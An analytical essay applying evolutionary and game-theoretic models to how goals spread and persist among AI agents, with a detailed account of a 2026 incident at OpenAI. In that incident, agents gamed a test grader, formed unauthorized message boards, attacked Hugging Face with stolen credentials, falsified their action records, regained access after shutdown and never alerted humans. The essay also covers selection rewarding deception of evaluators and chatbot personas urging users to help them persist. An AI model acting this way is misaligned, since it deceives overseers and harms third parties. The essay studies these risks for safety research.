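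A regulator could stop machines that make slightly more copies from spreading, which the market can't do. Suppose a is 0.1, the errors are peaked, and the regulator destroys all machines with readings above 1.08. Ordinary machines then lose 2% of their copies and keep 0.98 each on average, while machines that make 1.01 copies lose 4.5% and keep about 0.965. The machines that make more copies now fall behind, although ordinary machines have to make slightly more than one copy each to replace their losses. Private buyers have no reason to be so strict, because as long as nearly all machines are ordinary, a high reading within the normal range is nearly always an error. Developers who want to prevent slow drift toward self-promotion may therefore have to discard some models that are probably fine.

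Some of the other assumptions favor the machines. Each AI installs its own software on whatever it builds, and nobody can edit that software or restore an older version. Today's developers can do both, although AI already helps to train AI, which Ely and Szentes mention as a present-day counterpart of their machines. The model also has no government that could ration electricity for the common good. Owners can unplug their machines, but no single owner gains by doing this in the final equilibrium, because electricity and machines both have a price of zero. The theorem shows which equilibria can last but doesn't describe how an economy would move from one to another. People would presumably notice that there was less and less to consume long before it reached zero.

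Buyers can eliminate an agent that diverts a large share of its work to copying itself, even if they monitor it poorly, but an agent that diverts very little may spread because nobody has a reason to reject it. This risk applies only to goals that increase copying. If the same agent diverted 1% of its output to canals instead and still made one copy of itself, it would gain no advantage in the model, however well it hid the canals.

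### AIs that design their successors

Ely and Szentes's machines only make copies of themselves, apart from rare errors, whereas Harris considers AIs that design a new program each time. People still determine each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power its successors get, but they don't control what it designs.

His model is a tree that branches from one original program. Each program proposes successors with fixed probabilities, and no program appears twice. A program's fitness is the number of descendants it has in the next generation, and these descendants divide among its possible successors according to the probabilities.

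Average fitness can fall over time despite selection. If the trait in the Price equation is fitness, the first term is the variance of fitness divided by its average, which is never negative. Without mutation, average fitness therefore can't fall, which is the biologist Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem". But if AIs redesign everything in each generation, the second term, the difference between successors and their predecessors, can outweigh the first. In the simplest case, each program has only one possible successor, which is less fit than the program it replaces. There are then no alternatives to select among, and fitness can fall to zero.

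A program's long-run success depends on what its descendants design. Harris measures it by the *lineage exponent*. If Z(t) is the size of a program's lineage after t generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is

g = limit of Z(t)^(1/t) as t grows

A lineage's exponent is its long-run growth factor per generation, which equals the geometric mean of its average fitness in each generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's lineage is twice the size of B's. After three, B's lineage is larger, at 3.4 units compared with 3. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 1.5, so B's lineage eventually takes over. Developers who compare only the two original programs would pick A because it has the higher fitness, even though its lineage grows more slowly in the long run.

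A program's descendants can't have a higher lineage exponent than the program itself, because its lineage includes theirs. When all the exponents exist, any branch whose exponent is lower than the original program's may flourish for a while, but its share of the population eventually goes to zero.

### Locking in a good design

Harris proves that fitness reaches its maximum if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. He calls the second condition *η-locking*.

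For example, suppose η is 10%, the first program has a fitness of 1, its redesigned successor has a fitness of 2, and every later redesign has a fitness of 0.5. Without locking, the fitness-2 program would disappear after one generation. With locking, a tenth of its descendants remain copies of it, and the number of these copies doubles every generation while the number of later redesigns falls. Five generations after the start, the locked fitness-2 programs make up 83% of the population.

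The general proof follows the same idea. For any fitness level just below the maximum, locked copies of some program above that level keep growing faster than the level allows. Harris shows that everything outside the group of such copies can't keep growing that fast, so the group takes over. It isn't enough for every program to have at least an η chance of producing a successor that is no less fit. This weaker condition guarantees a long-run growth factor of only η times the maximum, and average fitness may rise and fall forever.

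Developers can approximate locking by keeping old versions and continuing to run them. Unlike a locked copy in the model, however, an old version may lose fitness when its users' needs change or competitors improve. If fitness has no upper limit, a new program may also be so fit that its descendants outnumber all the older locked programs, even though most of those descendants are failures. With an η of 10%, programs with zero fitness could then continue to make up nearly 90% of the population.

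Maximum fitness also reveals little about a program's goals, since two programs with very different goals can get equal amounts of computing power, and the theorem doesn't favor either one. Harris shows that expected usefulness to humans settles at the level typical of the fittest programs, provided that average usefulness changes continuously with fitness and stays within limits. If the harm from one program has no limit, even a tiny share of bad programs can outweigh all the others. High average usefulness also isn't safe if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe.

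### When deception adds to fitness

Suppose people judge the programs themselves, and a program can gain computing power both by being capable and by deceiving its judges. Harris assumes that these two contributions to fitness add up and that capability and deception evolve independently. If capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 1, the maximum fitness is 11. With locking, average fitness approaches 11, so both contributions must approach their maximums. Even a small reward for deception therefore drives rewarded deception toward its maximum.

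The result assumes that capability and a talent for deception are independent. If developing the talent reduced capability, so that a program could have either 10 for capability and 0 for deception or 8 and 1, the honest program would win. The result also depends on deception raising a program's fitness. If judges caught deception often enough that it lowered fitness, selection would remove it, and Boudry says laboratories are achieving this now. The disagreement is thus partly about whether models that mislead their evaluators end up with more successors or fewer, which could be measured.

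As a remedy, Harris suggests limiting fitness and basing it on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. If the test is automatic, selection no longer rewards programs for deceiving human judges. He accepts that programs may still score well without doing what the test's designers wanted. Much of what people want from AI, such as honest advice, is also hard to score without human judgment. Developers could follow his suggestion for mathematics or chip design, but selection could still reward assistants for deceiving the people who judge them.

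Harris calls his conclusions provisional. The programs in his model don't communicate, form coalitions or react to what people do. They also can't merge code from different lineages, although such borrowing is one of Boudry and Friederich's main reasons for doubting that AI evolves like living things. Because each program designs successors by fixed probabilities, it can't notice that its evaluators have become stricter and design a successor to suit them. A capable AI might do that, so a goal its evaluators dislike could last longer than the model implies.

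## Goals that spread from agent to agent by message

An agent can spread its goal by persuading other agents to adopt it, even if it gains no copies, customers or computing power. The programs in Harris's model can't do this because they don't communicate. Agents built on language models can, because they take instructions from text, and other agents may have written much of the text they read.

### When persuasion is enough

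Epidemiologists judge whether a disease will spread by how many people each patient infects. For a goal, the corresponding number is

R = c × p × T

where c is how many agents a holder reaches per hour, p is the chance that an agent it reaches adopts the goal, and T is how many hours a holder keeps the goal and goes on sending messages. While the goal is rare, R is the number of agents that each holder converts before it stops. The goal spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

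Suppose an agent with the goal messages 10 agents per hour, 1% of them adopt the goal, and agents keep it for 20 hours on average. While the goal is rare, each agent that has it passes it to an average of 2 others, so R is 2. As the goal becomes common, more of the messages go to agents that already have it. If agents that drop the goal can adopt it again, the share of agents with the goal levels off at 1 − 1/R, which is one half in this example.

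The holder's own success doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose, though, that the goal also slows the growth of its holders' type by s per hour relative to everyone else. Adding persuasion to the replicator equation then gives

dx/dt = (cp − s) x (1 − x) − x/T

where x is the share of agents with the goal. In the example, cp is 0.1 and 1/T is 0.05, so the goal spreads from rarity as long as s is below 0.05. If s is 0.02, it levels off at 37.5% of the population. With copying alone, it would decline from the start.

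Unlike spread by message, inheritance by copying depends on what the environment rewards. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which an agent and all its copies face the same choice in every generation between pursuing their task and observing a rule of conduct. Only copies that choose the rewarded action reproduce. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%. A lineage that always pursues the task dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. The lineage that grows fastest has 80% of its copies pursue the task and 20% observe the rule, even though each copy is rewarded only 68% of the time.

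Copying can also spread goals that agents acquire through persuasion. In Brennan and colleagues' model, copies inherit what an agent has learned from experience. If an operator copies an agent along with its notes, a goal that the agent picked up from a message may pass to all the copies.

Copies of an agent may all react to a message in the same way, just as they may all keep quiet about a plot. A message with a 1% chance of persuading an agent would then usually persuade none of 100 copies, but occasionally persuade all of them.

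### Conventions and committed minorities

Agents adopt some ideas only after meeting several others that hold them. One agent can't spread such an idea alone, but a large enough group can spread it to every agent.

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studied how conventions form and change among agents, using the naming game. Two randomly paired agents each choose a name from a list without conferring. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its own last few rounds and doesn't know that it belongs to a larger group. The populations had between 24 and 200 agents and ran on three versions of Llama and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They settled on a shared name without any central direction. The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. When there were enough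 of these agents, the whole population switched to their name. The share needed varied between models.

A simple calculation shows why there is a threshold. Suppose agents use whichever of two names they have met more often in their last five meetings. Everyone starts with the old name, except for a committed share q that always uses the new one. When a share x of the population uses the new name, the chance that at least three of an agent's last five partners used it is

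h(x) = 10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵

so the share using it next is q + (1 − q)h(x). If q is 15%, the share settles at about 20%, and most ordinary agents stay with the old name. If q is above about 16.5%, the share keeps rising until everyone has switched. For agents that remember only three meetings, the threshold is 11%. Models that weigh their recent experience differently should therefore have different thresholds.

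An unusual goal that spreads in this way could stay rare for a long time, then take over once a few more agents hold it. But the naming game favors change, because switching names uses up no resources and agents earn points for matching their partners. An agent has much less reason to adopt a goal that uses up resources or conflicts with its instructions, so the experiment is better evidence about conventions than about goals.

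### How an aim spread among OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well tens of thousands of agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

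The agents' first unauthorized aim was to cheat on the test. Each task required an agent to use a particular weakness, but the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve that way. Agents with such tasks looked for other ways to get a passing grade. On the evening of July 8, one of them asked for help on what became the main board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

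The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the grader would check how they had found the answer and fail them for cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, though, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes and told it that the grader was strict. The new agent then organized hundreds of others to find a way around a check that didn't exist. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the recipients often delegated parts to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

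This is a clear case of a belief that spread without helping the agents that held it. An agent that had never heard of the strict grader might have submitted the answer and passed. However, the agents could read the same paper and make the same mistake independently, so we can't infer how many got the belief from a message by counting those that held it.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project, because agents hoped to find information there about how the grader worked. On July 11, after one agent reported a breakthrough, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Agents that discovered the board during this period joined the attack very quickly.

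The formula for R doesn't fit a public board well, since one message can reach everybody at once and remains after its author has stopped. The rate of joining is also weak evidence of how a typical agent would respond, because the agents that found the board were usually already looking for a way to cheat. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never took part.

### Habits that came from training

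The agents may have learned to use message boards before the test began. OpenAI's incident report traces the practice to training runs in May, when some agents couldn't complete their tasks without a file they had no access to. One left a note asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the notes became the first board.

On July 6, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software the agents had used for their message board, which erased the old messages. Two days later, agents whose model had trained while that board existed built another one in a different way. Erasing the messages didn't remove the habit, probably because the model had learned it in training.

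Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single experimental model. OpenAI says it trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The plan to attack Hugging Face spread by message, but the agents may all have inherited a readiness to join such plans. Nobody has separated the two influences, and Brennan and colleagues note that the observations don't establish how the agents acquired their behavior.

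An experiment could separate the effects of the messages, the model's training and the impossible tasks. It would show the same message board to agents from several models with different training, and give some agents possible tasks and others impossible ones. If only the experimental model's agents joined in, the messages would matter much less than the model's training.

### Whether the agents' goals changed

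OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. That doesn't mean the agents had stopped trying to pass the test. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
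|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to understand or reach the grader for about 60% of these agents, and to find solutions or records for roughly another 30%. Most had thus adopted a new plan for a goal they already had. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and they warn that the AI agents that made them were often unreliable. Those classifying agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack.

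Some agents put the group's goal ahead of their own. To learn more about the grader, the group needed experiments likely to make an agent fail its task. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others that had little budget left and urged them to volunteer. One agent promised to help but then tried to delay. After another agent reminded it that the results could save hundreds, it apparently decided to go ahead.

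Because of their false belief about the grader, agents that had seen the answer thought they had already spoiled their chances of passing and had little to lose by making these sacrifices. One agent with a very large budget left reasoned that its prospects might already be "near zero" and that sacrificing itself was rational.

But agents that hadn't given up also helped others. They freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no free riding. This is some evidence that agents can adopt a group's goal from what they read. The sharing could also be the effect of training them to collaborate, with agents using the messages only to learn whom to help.

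Some agents may also have joined because others had. One agent recognized that the attack was outside its task but decided to continue because the "task [was] impossible, peers doing it." If other agents reasoned this way, each new participant made the next agent more likely to join, much as in the naming game.

### The agents that refused

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part, concluding that another agent was doing something malicious and that it should stay away. Chassang quotes a similar refusal, possibly by a different agent, which called the attack "clearly unethical."

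Another agent refused only part of the plan. It had gained the ability to delete or restart some of Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it because of the ethical risk, but it kept using stolen credentials.

In one case, an agent that had found a way to send email from someone else's account considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset. It asked the group for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the first agent complied. The second agent had apparently made some of the discoveries that started the attack, so it was objecting only to this method, not to the attack itself.

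No agent is known to have alerted a human. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered reporting what others were doing, but none tried. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and some saw no way to reach anyone outside but didn't look for one. Others took the problem to the board, as if the group were the proper authority. The agent that stayed away from the attack isn't described as trying to stop the others.

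If each of the 1,200 agents had even a 0.5% independent chance of alerting someone, the chance of at least one alert would be 99.8%. No agent alerted anyone, which suggests that the chance was much smaller or that the agents, nearly all of which ran on one model, tended to make the same decision. Either explanation would weaken the hope that such agents will police each other.

Chassang suggests training agents to recognize problematic behavior in others, preserve the evidence and report it. An obvious first step would be to give agents a reporting channel and tell them about it, since it is hard to know how many would have reported if they'd had one. In the formula, an agent that refuses reduces the number of potential converts by one, but a report can end the spread if it leads humans to close the board.

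The investigators may have missed some refusals. Their checks for whether agents knew they were acting outside their tasks covered only 10 to 30 records. The 500 or so agents that used the board without joining the attack don't count as refusals, because many may have stopped running before it began. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, fewer than 10% didn't join, and their reasons are mostly unknown.

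### Selection among ideas

In Chassang's farming game, whole constitutions pass from one farm to another. He thinks the incident fits a different kind of evolution, in which ideas are copied instead. Richard Dawkins called such ideas memes in 1976, by analogy with genes. On this reading, the board and the agents' visible successes helped some agents persuade others to share their view of the task. Chassang notes that the reports contain no sign that agents made full copies of themselves. OpenAI launched the agents, and the influential ones gained their influence by sending messages.

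The best evidence for selection among ideas comes from the agents' conventions and tools. On July 9, one agent created a personal mailbox, a separate place on the board where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one, apparently without knowing about the first, and its teammates began to use it. About eight hours after that, a third agent set up a mailbox. Within minutes, a fourth looked at it and decided to copy what it called a new convention. By July 13, agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

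Agents also shared a technique for falsifying the records of their own actions. At least three agents had found such a technique before the version that spread appeared, but unlike the agent behind that version, they don't seem to have posted easy-to-use instructions. Wijk and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason the earlier versions didn't spread. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records show agents using the technique, mostly in small tests.

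These examples meet Lewontin's conditions fairly well. The ideas varied, some spread more than others, and agents passed them on in recognizable form. Goals meet the conditions less clearly. Chassang quotes an agent that noticed it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work, which suggests that its aims had drifted. But there is little sign that several goals competed for adoption on the board, and the agents already shared the aim of passing an impossible test.

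Chassang compares the exchange of ideas to the exchange of plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, sometimes across species. Plasmids can carry antibiotic resistance into bacteria that don't descend from the ones in which it evolved. Similarly, a message can carry a strategy to an agent with different training. He concludes that after an incident, developers should find the files that rogue agents created or used, and keep other agents away from those files.

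Later events support this advice. Around the start of July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, probably because of an outside process. Activity on the board fell sharply, but their messages remained. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the earlier group's method of signing messages to prove who had sent them. On July 19, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left and used it to regain access to the same system.

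Shutting down the agents therefore didn't eliminate their ideas, and erasing the messages two weeks earlier hadn't ended the habit of building boards. OpenAI eventually dealt with both problems when it disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, on July 20, and stopped all training and use of the experimental model, by July 25.

### Chatbot personas that users pass on

People can also carry a goal from one AI to another. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes chatbot personas that talk about their own awakening and encourage users to help them persist. Most of her cases involve ChatGPT, particularly GPT-4o. Some users post texts written with or by these personas, including prompts, which Lopez calls seeds, meant to produce a similar persona in someone else's chat. She calls the personas parasitic because they seem to spread through their users' efforts,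 sometimes in ways that harm those users.

A persona can spread in this way if its users post its seeds and other people try them, even if it isn't good at the work people normally want from a chatbot. Suppose 500 people read each user's posts, 1% of the readers try a seed, and 10% of those post their own. Each user then recruits 0.5 others on average, and the persona dies out unless new users keep arriving at it independently. If 3% of readers try a seed, each user recruits 1.5 others, and the persona spreads.

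Lopez's evidence can't show which of these is closer to the truth. It consists mainly of public posts that she found and interpreted herself. Such posts leave out people who tried a seed and lost interest, and those who developed a similar persona but never mentioned it. They also don't show how much of a persona came from the model and how much from a user who wanted to talk about awakening.

Similar personas could also appear in many places without transmission, because people had similar conversations with the same model. To distinguish this from spread, researchers could start some new chats with seeds and others with ordinary prompts of the same length, then compare the resulting personas. They would also need to follow a sample of readers and count how many later posted seeds of their own.

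## How rare goals survive without being the fittest

A chatbot persona that recruits too few users to spread can still last if new users keep arriving at it independently. Other goals can also persist indefinitely in a population, even though the agents that hold them increase in number more slowly than the rest. How long these goals persist depends on what offsets that disadvantage.

### Constant resupply

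Suppose one copy in 1,000 acquires an unusual goal by mistake, and this goal lowers an agent's growth by 5% per generation. In a population of constant size, each mistake starts a line that averages 1 agent in its first generation, 0.95 in its second, 0.9 in its third, and so on. Over all generations, these averages add up to 1/0.05, or 20. One mistake per 1,000 agents in every generation therefore maintains about 20 unusual agents per 1,000, or 2%.

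In general, the share of agents with a rare goal settles at the rate at which errors create the goal, divided by the fraction by which the goal lowers growth. Biologists call this equilibrium mutation–selection balance. With an error rate of 0.1%, a goal that lowers growth by 1% would settle at 10% of agents, and one that halves growth would settle at 0.2%. If the goal lowers growth by less than the error rate, selection is too weak to keep it rare, and the goal takes over unless enough errors remove it.

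Opposition alone can't eliminate the unusual agents. Even if a boycott prevented all of them from being copied, copying errors would still produce 0.1% of each generation, or 1,000 agents in a population of a million. Halving the error rate halves their share, however large their disadvantage. If the errors stopped altogether, the original 2% share would halve about every 14 generations.

Among AI agents, new cases of an unusual goal could come from faulty fine-tuning, a user's odd instructions or persuasive messages. These cases may not appear steadily, because one bad update can change every instance of a model at once. If they don't, the formula gives a long-run average at best. In a small population, the unusual goal may be absent most of the time and very occasionally take over by chance.

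In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), 512 simulated users choose and instruct AI assistants, and less successful users tend to imitate more successful ones. The simulation also includes random changes, so the population keeps fluctuating around a typical mix and never settles on a single type. One would expect this from ongoing random changes alone, so it doesn't show whether any particular minority had another reason to persist.

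### An advantage that comes from being rare

In the Hawk–Dove game, two agents meet over a prize worth 4 units. Two Doves split it. A Hawk takes all of it from a Dove. Two Hawks fight until one wins the prize and the other is injured and loses 10 units, so each averages (4 − 10)/2 = −3. If Hawks make up a share h of the population, a Hawk averages 4 − 7h per meeting and a Dove averages 2 − 2h.

| Share of Hawks | A Hawk earns | A Dove earns |
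|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.93 | 1.98 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 60% | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Hawks do very well when they are rare because they mostly meet Doves. Their share rises until it reaches 40%, where both types earn 1.2 units, and falls if it goes any higher. Everyone would earn 2 units if all were Doves, so a type can persist permanently and still leave the whole population worse off.

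This kind of advantage can also sustain a goal that uses up resources. Suppose only the agents that have an unusual goal will fight, and pursuing that goal uses up 0.5 units of each one's resources per meeting. They then settle at 30% of the population instead of 40%. If it uses up 2 units or more, they disappear.

However, the advantage comes from fighting, which other agents can copy. If some ordinary agents also start to fight, they earn 0.5 units more than the unusual Hawks and eventually replace them. Another possible outcome is a single type whose members each fight in 40% of their meetings. The population would then have as much aggression as before but no aggressive minority.

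### Clusters

Assortment can also protect agents that help others at a loss to themselves. Suppose a helper loses 1 unit and gives its partner 3. If a rare helper meets another helper with probability σ, it gains 3σ − 1 on average. Selfish agents meet almost no helpers and gain about nothing, so helpers spread if σ is above one third.

Location can produce this kind of assortment without any agent choosing its partners. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a game that Nowak and May introduced in 1992 to show that local interactions can maintain cooperation indefinitely. In the version in Nowak's *Evolutionary Dynamics* (2006), each agent occupies a square on a board and plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with its eight neighbors. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn practically nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns b, which is more than 1, and the cooperator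 earns nothing. Each square then takes the type of the highest earner among its occupant and the occupant's neighbors.

If agents met at random, defectors would always earn about b times as much as cooperators, and the cooperators would vanish. On the board, a lone cooperator among defectors also disappears at once. But each cooperator in a block of four earns 3 from the others, while a defector next to the block touches at most two cooperators and earns 2b. The block therefore grows if b is below 1.5 and disappears if it is above 1.5.

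A block of nine cooperators is harder to remove, because the cooperator in the middle earns 8 and no defector next to the block earns more than 3b. The block stops growing when b exceeds 5/3 but does not shrink until b reaches 8/3. When b is between 1.6 and 5/3, clusters of cooperators and defectors keep growing, colliding and breaking up, and cooperators make up about 30% of the population from most starting positions. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein) confirms earlier simulation results by analyzing the local payoffs. It identifies conditions in which defectors take over completely and others in which a minority of cooperators survives in small clusters.

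Clustering offers less protection when agents can interact over longer distances. When Nowak places agents at random and has each interact with everyone within a fixed distance, cooperators survive only if that distance is below a certain limit. Clustering is therefore unlikely to help AI agents that can contact anyone.

How agents replace one another also matters. Suppose an agent disappears at random and its neighbors compete for the vacancy, with more successful neighbors more likely to win. According to *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, helpers then prevail if the benefit they provide, divided by what they give up, exceeds the number of neighbors each agent has. In the example where helping uses 1 unit and provides 3, they prevail with two neighbors each but not with four. If a successful agent instead reproduces first and its copy displaces a neighbor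 at random, defectors always win. Helpers would therefore do better under an operator that closes agents at random and lets their neighbors expand than under one that lets successful agents push others out.

Group membership can have a similar effect. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* finds that in models where agents interact only within their own groups, cooperation requires the smallest benefit when agents move between groups at an intermediate rate. Exploiters can presumably catch up with helpers in every group if agents rarely move, while constant movement mixes the groups too much to protect helpers.

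### Niches

A minority can also avoid competition by using a resource that others can't. Suppose modern machines have room for 1,000 agents, and unusual agents multiply 5% more slowly there than ordinary ones. Old machines have room for another 20 agents, but only unusual agents can run on them. Selection removes the unusual agents from the modern machines, but it can't reduce their total below 20.

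The niche can also keep supplying unusual agents to the main population. If five copies per generation move from the old machines to the modern ones, they take 0.5% of the places there. With a handicap of 5%, the unusual agents' share on modern machines settles at 10%, even though their niche has only 20 places.

This works only while competitors don't use the resource. Once ordinary agents learn to run on the old machines, the unusual agents lose their refuge and their supply of newcomers.

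### Hedging against a changing environment

A minority behavior can also survive as a hedge. In 80% of generations in Brennan and colleagues' model, only copies that complete the task reproduce, and in the other 20%, only copies that follow the rule of conduct do. A lineage that always completes the task lasts five generations on average, and one that always follows the rule lasts 1.25.

A lineage can last if some of its copies complete the task and others observe the rule. Suppose that every successful copy leaves m copies, and that selection rewards completing the task in eight of ten typical generations and observing the rule in the other two. If 80% of a lineage's copies always complete the task and 20% observe the rule, the lineage multiplies by 0.8⁸ × 0.2² × m¹⁰ over the ten generations, or 0.606m per generation. With a 90/10 split, it multiplies by 0.9⁸ × 0.1² × m¹⁰, or 0.580m per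 generation. After 100 generations, the 80/20 lineage is about 85 times as large as the 90/10 lineage.

Copies in the 90/10 lineage succeed more often than those in the 80/20 lineage, 74% of the time against 68%. But when a generation rewards conduct, only a tenth of them reproduce instead of a fifth, and later success can't make up for those losses. Brennan and colleagues prove that a lineage grows fastest when its split matches how often the environment rewards each action. Any other split reduces growth by the relative entropy between that split and the reward frequencies, the same quantity that measures the error in a trader's beliefs in the survival index.

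The behavior persists because copies that complete the task also have descendants that observe the rule. This doesn't protect a separate type that always observes it. An unusual goal could therefore survive as something a model pursues occasionally, or that a fraction of its copies pursue, even if any lineage that always pursued it would die out.

### How later training undoes learned conduct

A developer may not know how often people will reward each action, so Brennan and colleagues also consider an agent that learns. For each kind of situation, it counts how often people have rewarded the task and completes the task with roughly that frequency. For example, suppose that people never reward it for sharing a confidential document. After it has learned this from H experiences, the developer trains it in a test environment that rewards only task completion. If the agent starts with no preference,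 the share of its copies that break the rule after n rounds of this training is

(1 + n) / (2 + H + n)

After 100 experiences with people, about 1% of the copies break the rule. Half of them do after 100 rounds of task-only training, but an evaluator may notice a violation much sooner. In the table, a violation counts as likely once there is a 50% chance that the evaluator has seen one, assuming it checks one random copy per round. The forgetful learner moves a tenth of the way toward the most recent outcome each time.

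| Type of learner | Experiences with people | Rounds until half the copies break the rule | Rounds until a violation is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Remembers everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Remembers everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Forgetful | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Forgetful | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

With a hundred times as much experience, the learned conduct becomes a hundred times harder to reverse, but the first violation takes less than ten times as long to appear. The forgetful learner loses its good conduct within seven rounds, no matter how long people have trained it.

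The same formula describes exactly how selection changes the average split in a population where nobody learns, if lineages with every possible fixed split start out equally common. Rewarding conduct for a long time therefore leaves few lineages that break the rule often, and bringing them back takes about as long.

An agent that weighs the task against the rule by a fixed formula doesn't change during later training. But if it gives any weight to the task's value, it will almost certainly break the rule when the task is valuable enough. The learning agent avoids this because it responds to how often people reward an action, not to how valuable the task is.

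Brennan and colleagues tested some of these ideas on small neural networks. The networks saw 144 kinds of situation, including 60 in which people never reward the task. They trained for 20,000 rounds with simulated human rewards and then for 3,000 rounds that rewarded only the task. The networks that learned to predict which action people would reward differed greatly depending on their memory:

- Those that kept training on their whole history broke the rule 12% of the time after about 21 task-only rounds per situation.
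- Those that trained only on the latest observation broke it more than 97% of the time after 3.5 rounds per situation.

Memory also made rule-breaking persist. When task-only training came first, networks that reviewed their whole history still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds with human rewards. Networks that did not review their whole history fell below 10% within about 30 rounds.

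Other networks used a standard form of reinforcement learning, which trained them to repeat their own successful actions. They almost always chose the action people rewarded more often. This is best for an individual copy, but it removes the hedge that would save a lineage. With full memory, these networks continued to obey their learned rules throughout the task-only training. The results are averages over five runs with very small networks, so they may not apply to language models. Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether they do.

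### What the hedge depends on

The advantage of an 80/20 split depends on all copies facing the same outcome. If they do so in only half of the generations and face independent outcomes in the rest, the best proportion of copies completing the task rises from 80% to 88%. It rises to 97% if outcomes are shared in a tenth of generations, and to 100% if they are never shared. A sudden platform-wide rule can therefore preserve a minority behavior that customers would eliminate if each judged their own agent separately.

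The penalty for breaking the rule must also be severe. If copies that break it keep a tenth of their usual offspring when the environment rewards conduct, it is best for 89% of copies to complete the task. If they keep a fifth or more, it is best for no copy to observe the rule. This condition is hard to meet, because an agent that annoys a customer may well still get other work.

The model also assumes a lineage so large that exactly the intended fraction of copies takes each action. If ten copies each independently have a 20% chance of observing the rule, there is an 11% chance that none does, and a generation that rewards conduct would then end the lineage. If the copies always make the same choice, adding more of them does not reduce the risk.

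### An owner who keeps paying

Someone who values an unusual goal can pay to keep agents that hold it running. If the goal slows growth by 5%, the owner has to add one agent for every 19 in each generation to keep its share constant. When the rest of the population doubles every generation, the cost doubles too, reaching about 1,000 times the original amount after ten generations. Keeping a fixed number of agents costs less, but their share then falls toward zero. Either arrangement ends when the owner can no longer pay or loses interest.

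Replacing lost agents doesn't always keep a group alive. In one of Brennan and colleagues' calculations, an operator restores a group to 100 copies after each round, but only if at least one copy has survived. The agents start with a very strong belief that people never reward a certain action, when people actually reward it 5% of the time. The group has a 0.1% chance of lasting 139 rounds, compared with 92% for a group whose agents start without a strong belief. An owner with an archived copy could restart the group, but would have to do so repeatedly.

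*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies a population in which some AI agents spend resources on helping people, while others spend everything on reproduction. Helping is costly, but people's support can make it worthwhile. Copies in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a failure can hit all of them at once. If people are more likely to restore the helpful agents, helping works like insurance against such failures.

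For example, suppose that a helpful lineage grows 5% more slowly than a selfish one, and that a failure destroys both every 50 generations. By then, the helpful lineage has fallen to 7.7% of the selfish one's size. If people restore half of the helpful copies but only 1% of the selfish ones, the helpful lineage ends up nearly four times as large as the selfish one. But if the selfish lineage recovers more than about 4% of its copies, because people make mistakes or it can restore itself, the helpful lineage ends up smaller.

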